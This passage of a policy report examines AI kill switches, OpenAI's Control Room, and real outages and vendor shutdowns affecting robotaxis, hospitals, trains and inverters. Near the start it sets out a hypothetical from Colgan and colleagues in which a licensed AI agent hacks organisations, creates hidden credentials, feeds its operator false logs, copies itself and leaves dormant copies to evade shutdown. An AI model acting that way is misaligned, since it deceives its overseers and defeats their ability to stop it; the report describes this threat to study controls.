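A stop also has to reach every place where the system runs. Banks and trading firms run important software in several cloud regions so that it survives the loss of any one data centre. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* points out that, because of this precaution, shutting a data centre does not stop the system. Traffic moves to another region, backup copies start up, and tasks already in the queue still run. The shutdown may also cut off unrelated trading and settlement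 systems in the same building.

A-Team Insight recommends that firms keep a record of where each AI system runs, which credentials it holds and which tools it can use. A firm could then cancel one system's credentials and freeze its task queue without affecting anything else. A hospital could do the same, but a government official acting from outside would first have to get the record from the hospital.

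Copies that the switch holder doesn't control are harder to stop. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and a closed model may be equally impossible to recall once its developer has licensed it to someone else. In a scenario by Colgan and colleagues, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no way to stop the system. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates credentials that the firm doesn't know about, feeds the firm false logs, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees.

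Their list of possible responses starts with detecting the problem, followed by cutting the agent's network access and credentials, stopping the model, closing the data centre, and compelling network companies to block its traffic. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise. In the scenario, false logs prevent detection, unknown credentials let the agent keep its access, and the licence prevents people from stopping the model.

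Five measures may be little safer than one if they can fail together. If each failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all five would fail once in 100,000 cases. But Colgan and colleagues argue that a capable system would try to cause several failures together, for example by deceiving the people who would order a shutdown and taking over the computers that would carry it out. The chance of all five failing could then be much closer to one in ten.

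If every method of remote revocation failed, officials could try to cut the facility's power, but electricity law would slow them down. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the power grid don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or anticipate a computing facility that could harm people thousands of miles away within minutes. Officials might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself to another site while they waited. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so many smaller and less visible sites could host the copy. Even with a court order, officials would have to find the right building and deal with its backup generators.

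The Brown paper gives good reasons not to treat a power cut as a fallback. It applies much less to remote switches held by developers, because it deliberately excludes controls on the model itself. It also excludes emergencies so grave that officials would ignore the law.

Gruetzemacher adds that stopping such an agent might not end the danger, since dormant copies on other devices could start up once officials relaxed the restrictions. Someone would have to find those copies before a hospital reconnected its systems.

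### Halting a job in 35 seconds

A developer that runs a model on its own servers avoids most of these obstacles. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

*OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. Monitoring software sends Control Room the job's number, and the servers refuse the job's requests for model output once they check its permission and find it revoked. This can take up to 35 seconds because the servers briefly store recent permissions instead of checking afresh for every request. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. The method also works on a job spread over many machines, since the job still needs permission to get any output.

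The 35 seconds cover only the last of the three delays. OpenAI's staff have 30 minutes to clear a severe alert, about fifty times as long, and the company took eleven days to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents. A faster halt would have saved almost no time in that case. Control Room's record of every job might have helped staff more when they searched in late July for the last running version of the model.

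OpenAI can also shorten the decision. For some risks, the monitoring software pauses the job without waiting for a person. This makes wrongful stops more likely, but a wrongly paused research job can start again, so the researcher loses only some time.

Control Room is fail-closed for the same reason. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse every request from the jobs it covers until it is working again. If a hospital service used the same rule, the control system would become a single point of failure. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI runs its customer services on a separate, more centralised system with its own procedures for taking models offline, but gives no figure for how long halting them takes.

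## Cloud and control-link outages on roads and in hospitals

OpenAI can let Control Room reject every research job when it breaks down, because research can wait, but a taxi in the middle of a junction or a hospital ward that needs its medicine lists can't. The case for a control link in such services depends partly on how often the central system fails by accident and how much harm those failures cause.

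No complete public count of these failures exists, so most of the evidence comes from single cases. News reports call nearly all of them outages, but the remedy depends on the cause. A device that has lost its link needs a way to reach a safe state by itself. If the centre sends out a faulty command or update, a better link only spreads the fault faster. If the link works but too few people are answering requests for help, the operator needs more staff or devices that send fewer requests.

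### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis on the streets. Their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. It sometimes also requests confirmation from Waymo's remote staff that it is safe to go, and the car waits until someone answers.

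Waymo usually answers its cars' confirmation requests promptly. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that traffic signals first went dark at about noon and reported no notable trouble for the next five hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above the usual number and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo stopped offering rides and increased its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots. Rides resumed the next day, except where the power was still off.

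Most crossings went well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car drove on by itself, and in about 63 cases someone had to fetch it. Waymo notes that some of the stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently because it counted stops as cars.

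The cars caused harm by stopping where they obstructed emergency services. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars did this, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The hotline should have been the fallback when a car got stuck, but the surge that slowed replies to the cars also slowed the hotline.

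### Why the confirmation rule failed

Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, considered three explanations before Waymo had given its own. The blackout might have cut the cars' wireless links. The remote staff might have reached the cars but had no advice the software would accept. Or the staff might have received more requests than they could handle, and a badly managed queue might have made the delays worse.

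Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, so some cars may well have lost contact. But Waymo attributes the delays to a backlog of requests, which could form only if requests were getting through. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars. A shortage of remote staff was therefore probably the main cause of the delays, although lost links may have contributed.

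On an ordinary day, cars request help independently of one another, so a small staff can cover a large fleet. KQED reports that in March 2026 Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43. In a blackout, hundreds of cars run into the same problem in the same hour. As a hypothetical example, suppose the staff can answer 600 requests an hour. Most cars wait only moments if 500 requests arrive each hour, but if 700 arrive, the backlog grows by 100 an hour. A car that requests help after one hour then waits 10 minutes, and one that does so after three hours waits half an hour.

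Even if all 7,000 crossings had needed a one-minute check, the work would have taken less than 120 hours in total, or under two hours for 70 people. But the 70 would not all have been on shift, they also covered other cities, and the requests bunched together after five o'clock, around sunset. Smith also noticed that pictures from that evening showed stalled robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Staff may have needed to free the cars in a particular order. If the system treats each request separately, an operator can clear a car to go while its path is still blocked, and the car may soon need help again.

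Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early on, when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller blackouts. For a single car, the checks are sensible because a wait of a few seconds does far less harm than a crash. They failed at scale because they were suitable only while waiting did little harm. A car standing in a junction is not in a safe state, and the longer it stands there, the more likely it is to block an ambulance.

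Smith wants the engineering standard for automated driving to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Under that standard, a Level 4 car has to reach a safe condition without human help, while a Level 3 car can rely on a person to take over. Smith says a car arguably belongs in Level 3 if it pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for remote staff when a human driver would not pause there.

A hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose the medicine program sends a pharmacist every dose it reads with low confidence. That might mean a few checks per ward on most days, but hundreds in a morning after a faulty update. Patients would then wait for their drugs even though the program, the link and the pharmacists were all working.

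### What Waymo changed

Waymo also used the control link to help end the jam. About 55 minutes after the requests began to pile up, it directed its cars to pull over and park, a remote stop that left them in a safe state. It then brought them back to the depots in waves.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should shorten that delay. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there send fewer requests and cross intersections more decisively. At a hearing in March 2026, its representatives described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems.

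Marking a region makes the cars fail open where they used to fail closed. That seems right for a junction that the software can interpret well, but it removes a human check when other drivers are behaving unpredictably. A car that has lost contact also can't receive the marking, so a blackout that took down the phone networks completely would leave the cars following the old rule with no way to reach a person.

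City officials wanted firmer commitments from Waymo. Its representatives wouldn't tell them how many extra staff the company had hired for surges, and wouldn't commit to feeding the city's "avoid the area" notices into the cars' software. Since 1 July 2026, state law has required companies to let emergency crews reach a human operator within 30 seconds, compared with the 53 minutes the dispatcher spent on hold.

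Waymo's cars have blocked San Francisco's streets at least twice more. On 4 July 2026, dozens got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its service after several cars could not get through flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Neither report cites a shortage of remote staff as a cause. A fix for dark traffic signals does little for cars on flooded streets, and the city has now had three such disruptions in eleven months.

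### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis blocking the roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars were affected. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

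In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), passenger Lu Guanggu says his car stopped abruptly on an elevated section of a ring road. Customer service did not answer his repeated calls. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded, and the 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.

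Another passenger pressed the emergency button and within seconds reached a person who also blamed the network and suggested getting out. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) describes one whose emergency calls kept cutting off and who rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. The stoppage evidently left too few people available to help that night, whereas in San Francisco the shortage of staff had caused the cars to stop.

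The cause is still uncertain. Police called it a suspected "system failure" and said the investigation was continuing. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's central system was more likely than a failure of the driving software, since so many cars stopped at once. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), states as fact that the cars lost contact with the cloud and stopped where they were as a safety measure, but names no source.

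The messages that passengers heard are consistent with a lost link. A network failure or a server crash at Baidu could have caused it, and a car would detect the same loss of connection in either case. A faulty command sent to the whole fleet could also have stopped many cars at once, and no public information rules that out. There is no evidence that Baidu or the government revoked the cars' permission to drive.

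In April, a city transport official promised to publish the findings. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that Apollo Go had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed. At the end of November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) still described the event only as an abnormal stoppage.

Whatever broke the connection, the cars' response made the harm worse. Zhu said they should ideally have pulled over. Lu's car eventually left the carriageway, so at least that one could still drive.

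### The permit freeze

The official response to the hours-long failure lasted months. Apollo Go stopped taking orders throughout Wuhan on 1 April. Four weeks later, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg article published by The Star, reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for driverless vehicles. Its unnamed sources said that three national agencies had met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety. Companies couldn't add cars, start new tests or enter new cities.

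Reuters could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report of the suspension, and the ministries didn't respond to its questions, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. But later events support the report. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported on 23 July that China was allowing permits again after a suspension of several months. In October the carmaker Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026).

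The freeze applied only to new permits. It was milder than ordering every robotaxi in the country off the road, and it gave regulators time to find out whether other fleets had the same weakness. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide said their services in other cities were running normally.

Apollo Go's cars returned to some of Wuhan's outer districts in August, though users in one district waited a long time without getting a car. In November the city's authorities said the company was still running road tests to prepare for a phased return to commercial service.

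China has also drafted a rule for lost links. A draft of its safety standard for automated driving, finished in June, required the onboard system to respond sensibly on its own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. People's Daily Online's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the government released the final standard in August and that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. If the final text keeps that clause, it would directly cover failures like the one in Wuhan, as well as the one in San Francisco, where the cars had a link but nobody was free to answer.

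### The CrowdStrike update

Hospitals also had a mass failure on 19 July 2024, caused by an update to CrowdStrike's security software, which watches computers for signs of an attack. The update was a small file describing new behaviour to look for. It made the software check 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. Windows computers crashed when the software tried to read the missing one.

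CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The link to CrowdStrike was working when the file arrived, but many of the computers crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction, so staff had to delete the file from each one by hand.

In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (JAMA Network Open, 2025), Tully and colleagues scanned US hospitals' networks over the internet to see which services responded before, during and after the outage. Of the 2,232 hospitals whose networks they could observe, 759 (34%) had a disruption. They counted 1,098 services that stopped responding and identified 239 (22%) as directly involved in patient care, including access to health records and medical scans, and monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour.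 They couldn't tell what more than half of the 1,098 services did.

CrowdStrike disputed the study, objecting that the researchers had not confirmed that the affected networks ran its software, and that a failure in Microsoft's cloud around the same time could explain some of the disruptions. This criticism is fair. The 34% may be too high for this reason, but it may also be too low, because an outside scan can't detect a ward computer that crashes without affecting anything on the internet. The study didn't measure whether any patients were harmed.

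About 58% of the services were back within six hours, but roughly 8% took more than two days. If outage lengths had followed the exponential distribution in the grace-period model, only about one in a thousand outages would have lasted that long.

### What a bad update shows about off switches

Opponents of remote off switches can fairly cite the CrowdStrike outage as proof that one company's mistake can stop computers in hundreds of hospitals within an hour or so. The outage also shows the risk of sending updates quickly. CrowdStrike sent this kind of file to all its customers at once because the files deal with new threats and a delay leaves computers exposed. An emergency stop order would also have to go out to everyone at once.

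But the file was an update, which CrowdStrike could have sent even if its software had no off switch. A well-designed stop should also do less damage than a crash. Unlike the crashed computers, a hospital's medicine program stopped this way would finish saving the current lists, show staff why it had stopped, and keep its connection open so that the developer could restart it remotely.

Most updates don't need to arrive as quickly as a stop order. They can go to a few machines first, and operators can choose to receive them later than other customers. CrowdStrike introduced both practices after the failure.

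### Amazon's cloud in October 2025

Many companies rent servers from Amazon, whose largest group of data centres is in northern Virginia. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, programs there lost contact with DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's own services also rely on. The database was still working, but programs could not look up its network address.

Amazon attributes this to a rare timing error between two automatic programs that kept the list of the database's internet addresses up to date. One program fell behind and replaced the current list with an old one. The other then deleted the old list because it was out of date, which left no addresses. The cause was a faulty central command that no person had given, although it looked like a lost link to customers.

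Engineers restored the addresses in just under three hours, but the disruption lasted about fourteen and a half. Lapsed leases were part of the reason, which makes the outage relevant to expiring permissions. Amazon's management system holds leases on the physical servers and needs the database to renew them regularly, so leases lapsed while the database was out of reach. Programs already running on those servers kept running, but customers had trouble starting new ones.

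When the database came back, the management system tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. This took so long that leases timed out again before it finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to slow incoming requests and restart parts of the system, and they needed about three hours to restore all the leases. This was the same problem as in San Francisco, except that it involved servers instead of cars and there were no people in the queue.

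A developer that issues permissions to hospitals should therefore expect problems when its service returns as well as when it fails. It can have each device wait a random time before trying to renew, and give priority to the permissions closest to expiry. The length of the permission also matters, because a device with a 12-hour permission would have kept working through the three-hour loss of the database but not if the renewal service had stayed down for the full fourteen and a half hours.

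The outage also left owners of Eight Sleep's internet-connected mattress covers unable to adjust the temperature of their beds, because the controls went through Amazon's servers. Eight Sleep soon added a way to control the bed by Bluetooth from a nearby phone. Local controls like this are cheap and easy to build.

### Ignition locks that nobody could calibrate

US courts and state authorities often require people convicted of drunk driving to fit an alcohol lock, which lets the car start only after the driver gives a clean breath sample. In March 2026, an outage at Intoxalock, a large supplier of these locks, left some customers unable to start their cars. The company attributed the downtime to a cyberattack on 14 March, TechCrunch reported, but a server failure would have stranded customers in the same way.

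The locks need regular calibration to keep their readings accurate. If a driver misses a calibration appointment, the lock eventually stops the car from starting, so calibration also works as an expiring permission to drive. Service centres couldn't calibrate the locks during the downtime, so drivers whose deadline had arrived couldn't start their cars even when sober. Drivers with a recent calibration were unaffected.

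The share of drivers whose deadlines fall during an outage depends on how long the outage lasts compared with the interval between deadlines. If every lock needs calibration once in 60 days and the dates are spread evenly, about a tenth of drivers will have a deadline during a six-day outage. If calibration were due every 12 days, half of them would. Longer permissions therefore help even when some expire before the service is restored, because fewer fall due while it is down.

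Intoxalock's drivers also needed a way to extend a calibration deadline without the central system. For instance, a service centre could issue a signed code that gives the lock another two weeks. People who had lost their transport to work could have used such a code. The risk would be small, because the lock would still test the driver's breath, and a slightly overdue calibration is much less dangerous than having no lock.

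### How often such failures happen

Amazon published accounts of at least five major failures in its northern Virginia data centres between early 2017 and the end of 2025, or more than one every two years. A hospital that depends on those data centres faces at least that rate of outages, because its own internet connection and the developer's software can also fail. Anyone running a service that has to work every day should expect it to lose its central connection for several hours at least once every few years, and some neighbouring services to lose theirs at the same time.

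In the cases below, the length of an outage is a poor guide to the harm it caused. Waymo's worst hour endangered people more than most of Amazon's 14.5-hour outage did, because Waymo's cars had nowhere safe to wait.

| Case | Duration | Scale | Cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty file out for 78 minutes; about 8% of affected hospital services down for over two days | About 8.5 million computers; disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals observed | Faulty central update | Loss of records, scans and monitoring; effect on patients unknown |
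| Amazon cloud, October 2025 | About 14.5 hours | Customers of the northern Virginia data centres, and services that relied on them | Faulty automatic command, which customers experienced as a lost link | Widespread loss of online services |
| Waymo, December 2025 | About 55 minutes from overload to suspension; rides back the next day | 829 cars in the area; 1,593 stops of two minutes or more | Too few remote staff for the requests; lost links may have contributed | Blocked streets; an ambulance delayed for 40 minutes; firefighters obstructed |
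| Intoxalock, March 2026 | At least six days | Drivers whose calibration fell due | Loss of the central service after a cyberattack | Sober drivers unable to start their cars |
| Baidu, March 2026 | Up to about two hours for passengers; service in Wuhan suspended for about four months | At least 100 cars | No published finding; probably a lost link or a failed central service | Passengers stranded in traffic; some collisions but no reported injuries |

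## Shutdown as leverage: licence disputes, sanctions and intruders

Most of the failures on the roads and in hospitals were accidents. Suppliers have also stopped their customers' systems deliberately, to collect a debt or comply with sanctions, and intruders have used stolen passwords to shut systems down.

### Revlon's warehouses

In 1989 the cosmetics company Revlon hired Logisticon, a small Californian software firm, to write inventory software for its warehouses in Phoenix, Arizona, and Edison, New Jersey. Revlon complained that the software never worked properly. On 9 October 1990 it told Logisticon that it wanted to cancel the $1.2 million contract and would pay nothing more until Logisticon fixed the faults. A week later, in the early hours, Logisticon connected to Revlon's computers by telephone and disabled the software, according to The Seattle Times' *Revlon Business Halted After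 Software Repossessed By Phone* (1990).

Logisticon's president, Donald Gallagher, then told Revlon by fax that he had been "forced into using the only leverage available" and could restore the software within hours of an agreement on payment. Revlon sent hundreds of workers home. Logisticon restored the software after three days, and Revlon sued.

Time's *No Payment, No Lipstick* puts the disputed bill at $180,000. Revlon claimed that the shutdown had held up as much as $60 million in goods, more than 300 times the bill. Most of those goods presumably went out later, so the loss was much smaller, but it still gave Logisticon far more bargaining power than the debt alone would have. Shoppers were hardly affected. Revlon had two other distribution centres, and a spokesman said the shops wouldn't run short.

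Logisticon had annual sales of under $20 million, against Revlon's $3 billion, and Gallagher said that a company of its size had no other remedy left. A large customer can keep using software it hasn't paid for while a small supplier runs out of money for lawyers. Time compared the shutdown to repossessing a car, but the shutdown also stopped the work of hundreds of people who owed Logisticon nothing.

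### Electronic self-help

Lawyers call what Logisticon did "electronic self-help", which means that a supplier disables software instead of asking a court to enforce the contract. About a decade later, the practice became one of the most disputed parts of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law on software licences that a national body of lawyers drafted for US states to adopt if they wished.

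UCITA let a supplier disable software remotely, without a court order, if it believed the customer had seriously broken the licence. SCL's *UCITA* reports that supporters thought this an efficient remedy that smaller software companies might badly need. The supplier had to get the customer's separate agreement to this "self-help" term and give 15 days' notice, and it couldn't use self-help if it had reason to know that this would seriously harm public health or safety. On paper, the safety condition would have protected most hospitals. But the supplier would have judged both whether the customer was in breach and whether anyone was likely to get hurt, and a hospital could have challenged those judgements only in court.

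In August 2000 the drafters agreed to cut back the self-help provision and banned the practice for mass-market software, as *NCCUSL limiting UCITA self-help* (Richards, 2000) reported. Kaner's *The UCITA Amendments* describes a meeting in November 2001 that considered dozens of changes to the model law, thirty of them from a customer coalition that included librarians, retailers, manufacturers and banks. In 2002 the drafters banned electronic self-help altogether. *Amendments to UCITA approved* reports that they gave suppliers a faster route to court instead.

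The ban had little legal effect because, as Cox (2002) pointed out in *Free Speech for Software Critics?*, each state would have had to adopt it. Only Virginia and Maryland ever passed UCITA. In other states, the outcome depended mostly on the contract and on judges. *Lessons from some software / support related lawsuits* uses Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems to warn suppliers not to settle disputes by locking customers out of their own systems and data.

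The faster route to court is still a good idea. It deals with Logisticon's real complaint, that it couldn't get its money in time, and it leaves the warehouses running. If a hospital didn't pay a developer, the developer could get a quick judgment for the debt while the pharmacists kept receiving their medicine lists.

The 2000 changes also left in place a separate section on "electronic regulation of performance", which covered software that stops by itself when, for example, its agreed term ends. If a hospital's permission lasts 12 hours, a supplier that wants to be paid can stop the software by declining to renew. To protect the hospital, a ban on self-help has to cover refusing renewal as well as disabling software.

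### Patients' records behind a lock

Full Circle Health Care, a clinic with ten employees in Presque Isle, Maine, kept its patients' records on a server that it owned and housed in its own building. In July 2014, CompuGroup Medical, a German company that maintained the software, remotely locked the records of all 3,500 patients, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Billing dispute leaves Presque Isle clinic without access to electronic data* (2014).

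The clinic had bought the system from another supplier for $72,000 plus $300 to $600 a month. After CompuGroup took over that supplier, the monthly bill rose to $2,000. E. Victoria Grover, the physician assistant who ran the clinic, said CompuGroup also billed it for equipment that never arrived and charged up to 30% interest on the disputed balance. In the autumn of 2013, Grover said the clinic would pay nothing more until it received proper invoices. CompuGroup demanded $20,000, equal to ten months at the $2,000 rate (figures from Becker's Hospital Review, *OCR investigating EHR lockout case in Maine*).

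CompuGroup said the clinic had resisted its attempts to settle, and compared itself to an electricity company that cuts off a customer after a year without payment. The comparison is weak because the records belonged to the clinic under Maine law, whereas electricity belongs to the company until the customer uses it.

Grover asked for 48 hours' access, long enough to copy the records to a new supplier's system. A lawyer told Grover that getting the records by suing would take at least a year. Meanwhile the staff pieced together patients' histories from conversations, calls to hospitals and paper charts going back 25 years, which Grover had never shredded. The lost data was mostly three years of measurements such as weight and blood pressure. Some patients also lost the proof of medical spending that they needed to claim disability payments or subsidised winter heating fuel.

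An official of the Maine Medical Association told Bangor Daily News that another supplier had reportedly entered a practice near Freeport on the pretext of servicing its system, then switched off the practice's access over a bill. In a larger case, Milwaukee Health Services accused its supplier of disconnecting it from its own local servers in a billing dispute, endangering about 40,000 patients, according to Courthouse News' *Hospital Denied Access to Its Own Records*. A federal judge ruled on an injunction in July 2013, but the two sides didn't settle until December. According to the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Software companies versus doctors*, the settlement let Milwaukee Health Services move its data to another system and required it to return the supplier's software.

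Two years after the Maine lockout, the US health department gave providers clearer guidance. According to HHS's *May a business associate of a HIPAA covered entity block or terminate*, a supplier violates the federal health privacy rules if it uses a "kill switch" to settle a payment dispute and this makes patients' records inaccessible to the provider. The supplier must keep the records available as well as confidential. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *OCR* (2016) dates the guidance to 28 September 2016.

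Under the guidance, a hospital also breaks the rules if it signs a contract that prevents it from keeping its own records available, so it can't blame everything on the supplier.

For a hospital that relies on AI, the main weakness of the guidance is that it protects records but not the software that produces them. If a developer kept the hospital's medicine lists on its servers, the guidance would require it to hand them over even during a payment dispute, but not to produce new lists from the next day's notes. By the next afternoon, the pharmacists' lists would be a day out of date.

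### Trains that would not start

In 2022 several railways in Poland found that their Impuls trains, made by the Polish company Newag, wouldn't start after independent workshops serviced them. One workshop, SPS, faced a penalty of more than 2 million złoty (about €0.5 million) because it couldn't get four trains moving, according to ROLLINGSTOCK Agency's *Newaggate*. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out why the trains wouldn't start.

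Gizmodo reports that the researchers examined 30 trains and found locks in 24. Some locks engaged when a train stood still for ten days, and others when it entered certain areas. Woźniak (2024), in *Newag admits*, writes that those areas covered independent workshops. One train locked itself on 21 November and 21 December each year, and unlocked itself on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

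Newag denies installing the locks. In a white paper, Newag (2025) states that its software has never contained anything meant to make its products age prematurely. The company had earlier suggested that competitors or the researchers might have tampered with the trains. That is hard to believe of the researchers, since Newag says in its own lawsuit that they installed no modified software.

If Dragon Sector is right, whoever wrote the locks never had to demand money, because the trains seemed to break down after outside repairs and some railways sent them back to Newag and paid. Redford, q3k and MrTick report in *We've not been trained for this* that train operators told Polish parliamentarians they had paid more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, a job that took Newag ten minutes.

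Whoever wrote the locks had decided in advance when the trains would stop, so this was not strictly remote revocation. Dragon Sector says that nobody can update the trains' software over the internet or a mobile network, according to Railway Technology. Disconnecting a machine from its maker doesn't guarantee that the maker can't stop it, so the operator also needs the right to have someone inspect the software.

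Newag's lawsuit disputes that right. The company is demanding almost 6 million złoty from SPS and the researchers for copyright infringement. The researchers had copied the software and decompiled it, translating it back into a form people can read. The EU's Court of Justice had already ruled in Top System that a lawful buyer may decompile a program to correct errors, including by disabling a function that stops the program from working properly. Newag argues that the researchers corrected no error and only changed a stored setting, so they had no need to decompile anything. Woźniak replies that nobody could have known which setting to change without first understanding the program.

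The researchers did not fix locks that depended on the date rather than a stored setting, because changing the program would have required a new certification before the train could carry passengers. A hospital that found a hidden lock in a certified medical device might face the same problem.

Bilewicz (2024), then Poland's acting national prosecutor, told parliament that the regional prosecutor's office in Kraków was investigating whether someone had misled the users of several dozen Newag trains, causing them financial loss. Newag later offered railways a free licence for the control software, with the right to pass it on to others, according to ROLLINGSTOCK Agency's *Newag to make control system licence for Impuls trains open source*. Such a licence should make future repairs easier to defend in court.

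### Solar inverters

Customers can lose a system because of a dispute between other parties. In November 2024, some owners of solar inverters made by the Chinese company Deye found that they had stopped working. An inverter converts the current from solar panels into the kind that household appliances use. A message on the screen said that the inverter wasn't allowed in their country and told them to return it to the supplier. Some of the affected owners were in the US, where another company, Sol-Ark, had the right to sell Deye's technology under its own brand.

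Deye said an automatic check had detected units sold outside their authorised markets. That may be true, and a manufacturer can have good reasons to control where its products go. But the owners had paid for their inverters, and many wouldn't have known about the agreement between the two companies. Reuters later reported that it couldn't determine how many inverters had stopped. For a household with no grid connection, the inverter is a single point of failure, and returning it to the supplier wouldn't restore power that night.

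### Sanctions on an Indian refiner

On 18 July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Within days, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other online services. Nayara said that it had paid for its licences in full and that neither American nor Indian law required the cutoff. It sued in the Delhi High Court on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later.

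Microsoft demanded nothing from Nayara and probably just wanted to avoid breaking EU law, so Nayara couldn't have kept its service by paying its bill. A supplier that operates worldwide may follow whichever government's rules are strictest, so an Indian company using an American supplier lost its email because of a decision in Brussels.

Nayara got its services back in about a week, while Full Circle was still locked out after two months. Nayara was a large company in a country where Microsoft does a lot of business, and it could afford to sue at once. It also lost email rather than control of its refinery, so it could switch to another email provider while it waited. A small hospital that lost its medicine lists would have neither advantage.

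### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 was about a possible shutdown, which never happened. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

After Anthropic sued, the government's lawyers argued in March that Anthropic might try to switch off its technology, or alter how it behaved, during a military operation if it felt that the military had crossed the company's limits. Anthropic answered that it had no such switch on the Pentagon's networks.

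Two courts reached different results, and neither based its decision on a finding that Anthropic could switch off a model in use. In late March, a federal judge in California blocked the label, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it publicly. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the label "legally dubious" and notes that Anthropic was still fighting it in June, when the order about foreign nationals arrived.

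Even on a closed network, a developer keeps some influence because it can refuse to supply the next version or change its behaviour before delivery. The customer can guard against this by testing each new version and keeping the old one. Refusing to supply is also much less dangerous than a sudden shutdown, because the customer has months to find a replacement.

In this case, the Pentagon also had more power to harm Anthropic, its supplier, than Anthropic had to harm the Pentagon. The Pentagon could damage Anthropic's business with other customers by attaching a label to the company, whether or not the shutdown switch it feared existed.

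### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine's army depends on Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. Russian forces had also obtained terminals and were fitting some to drones. In early February 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals, and any terminal in Ukraine that wasn't on it stopped working. Russian units lost a connection they had come to rely on, as did some Ukrainians who hadn't yet registered their terminals.

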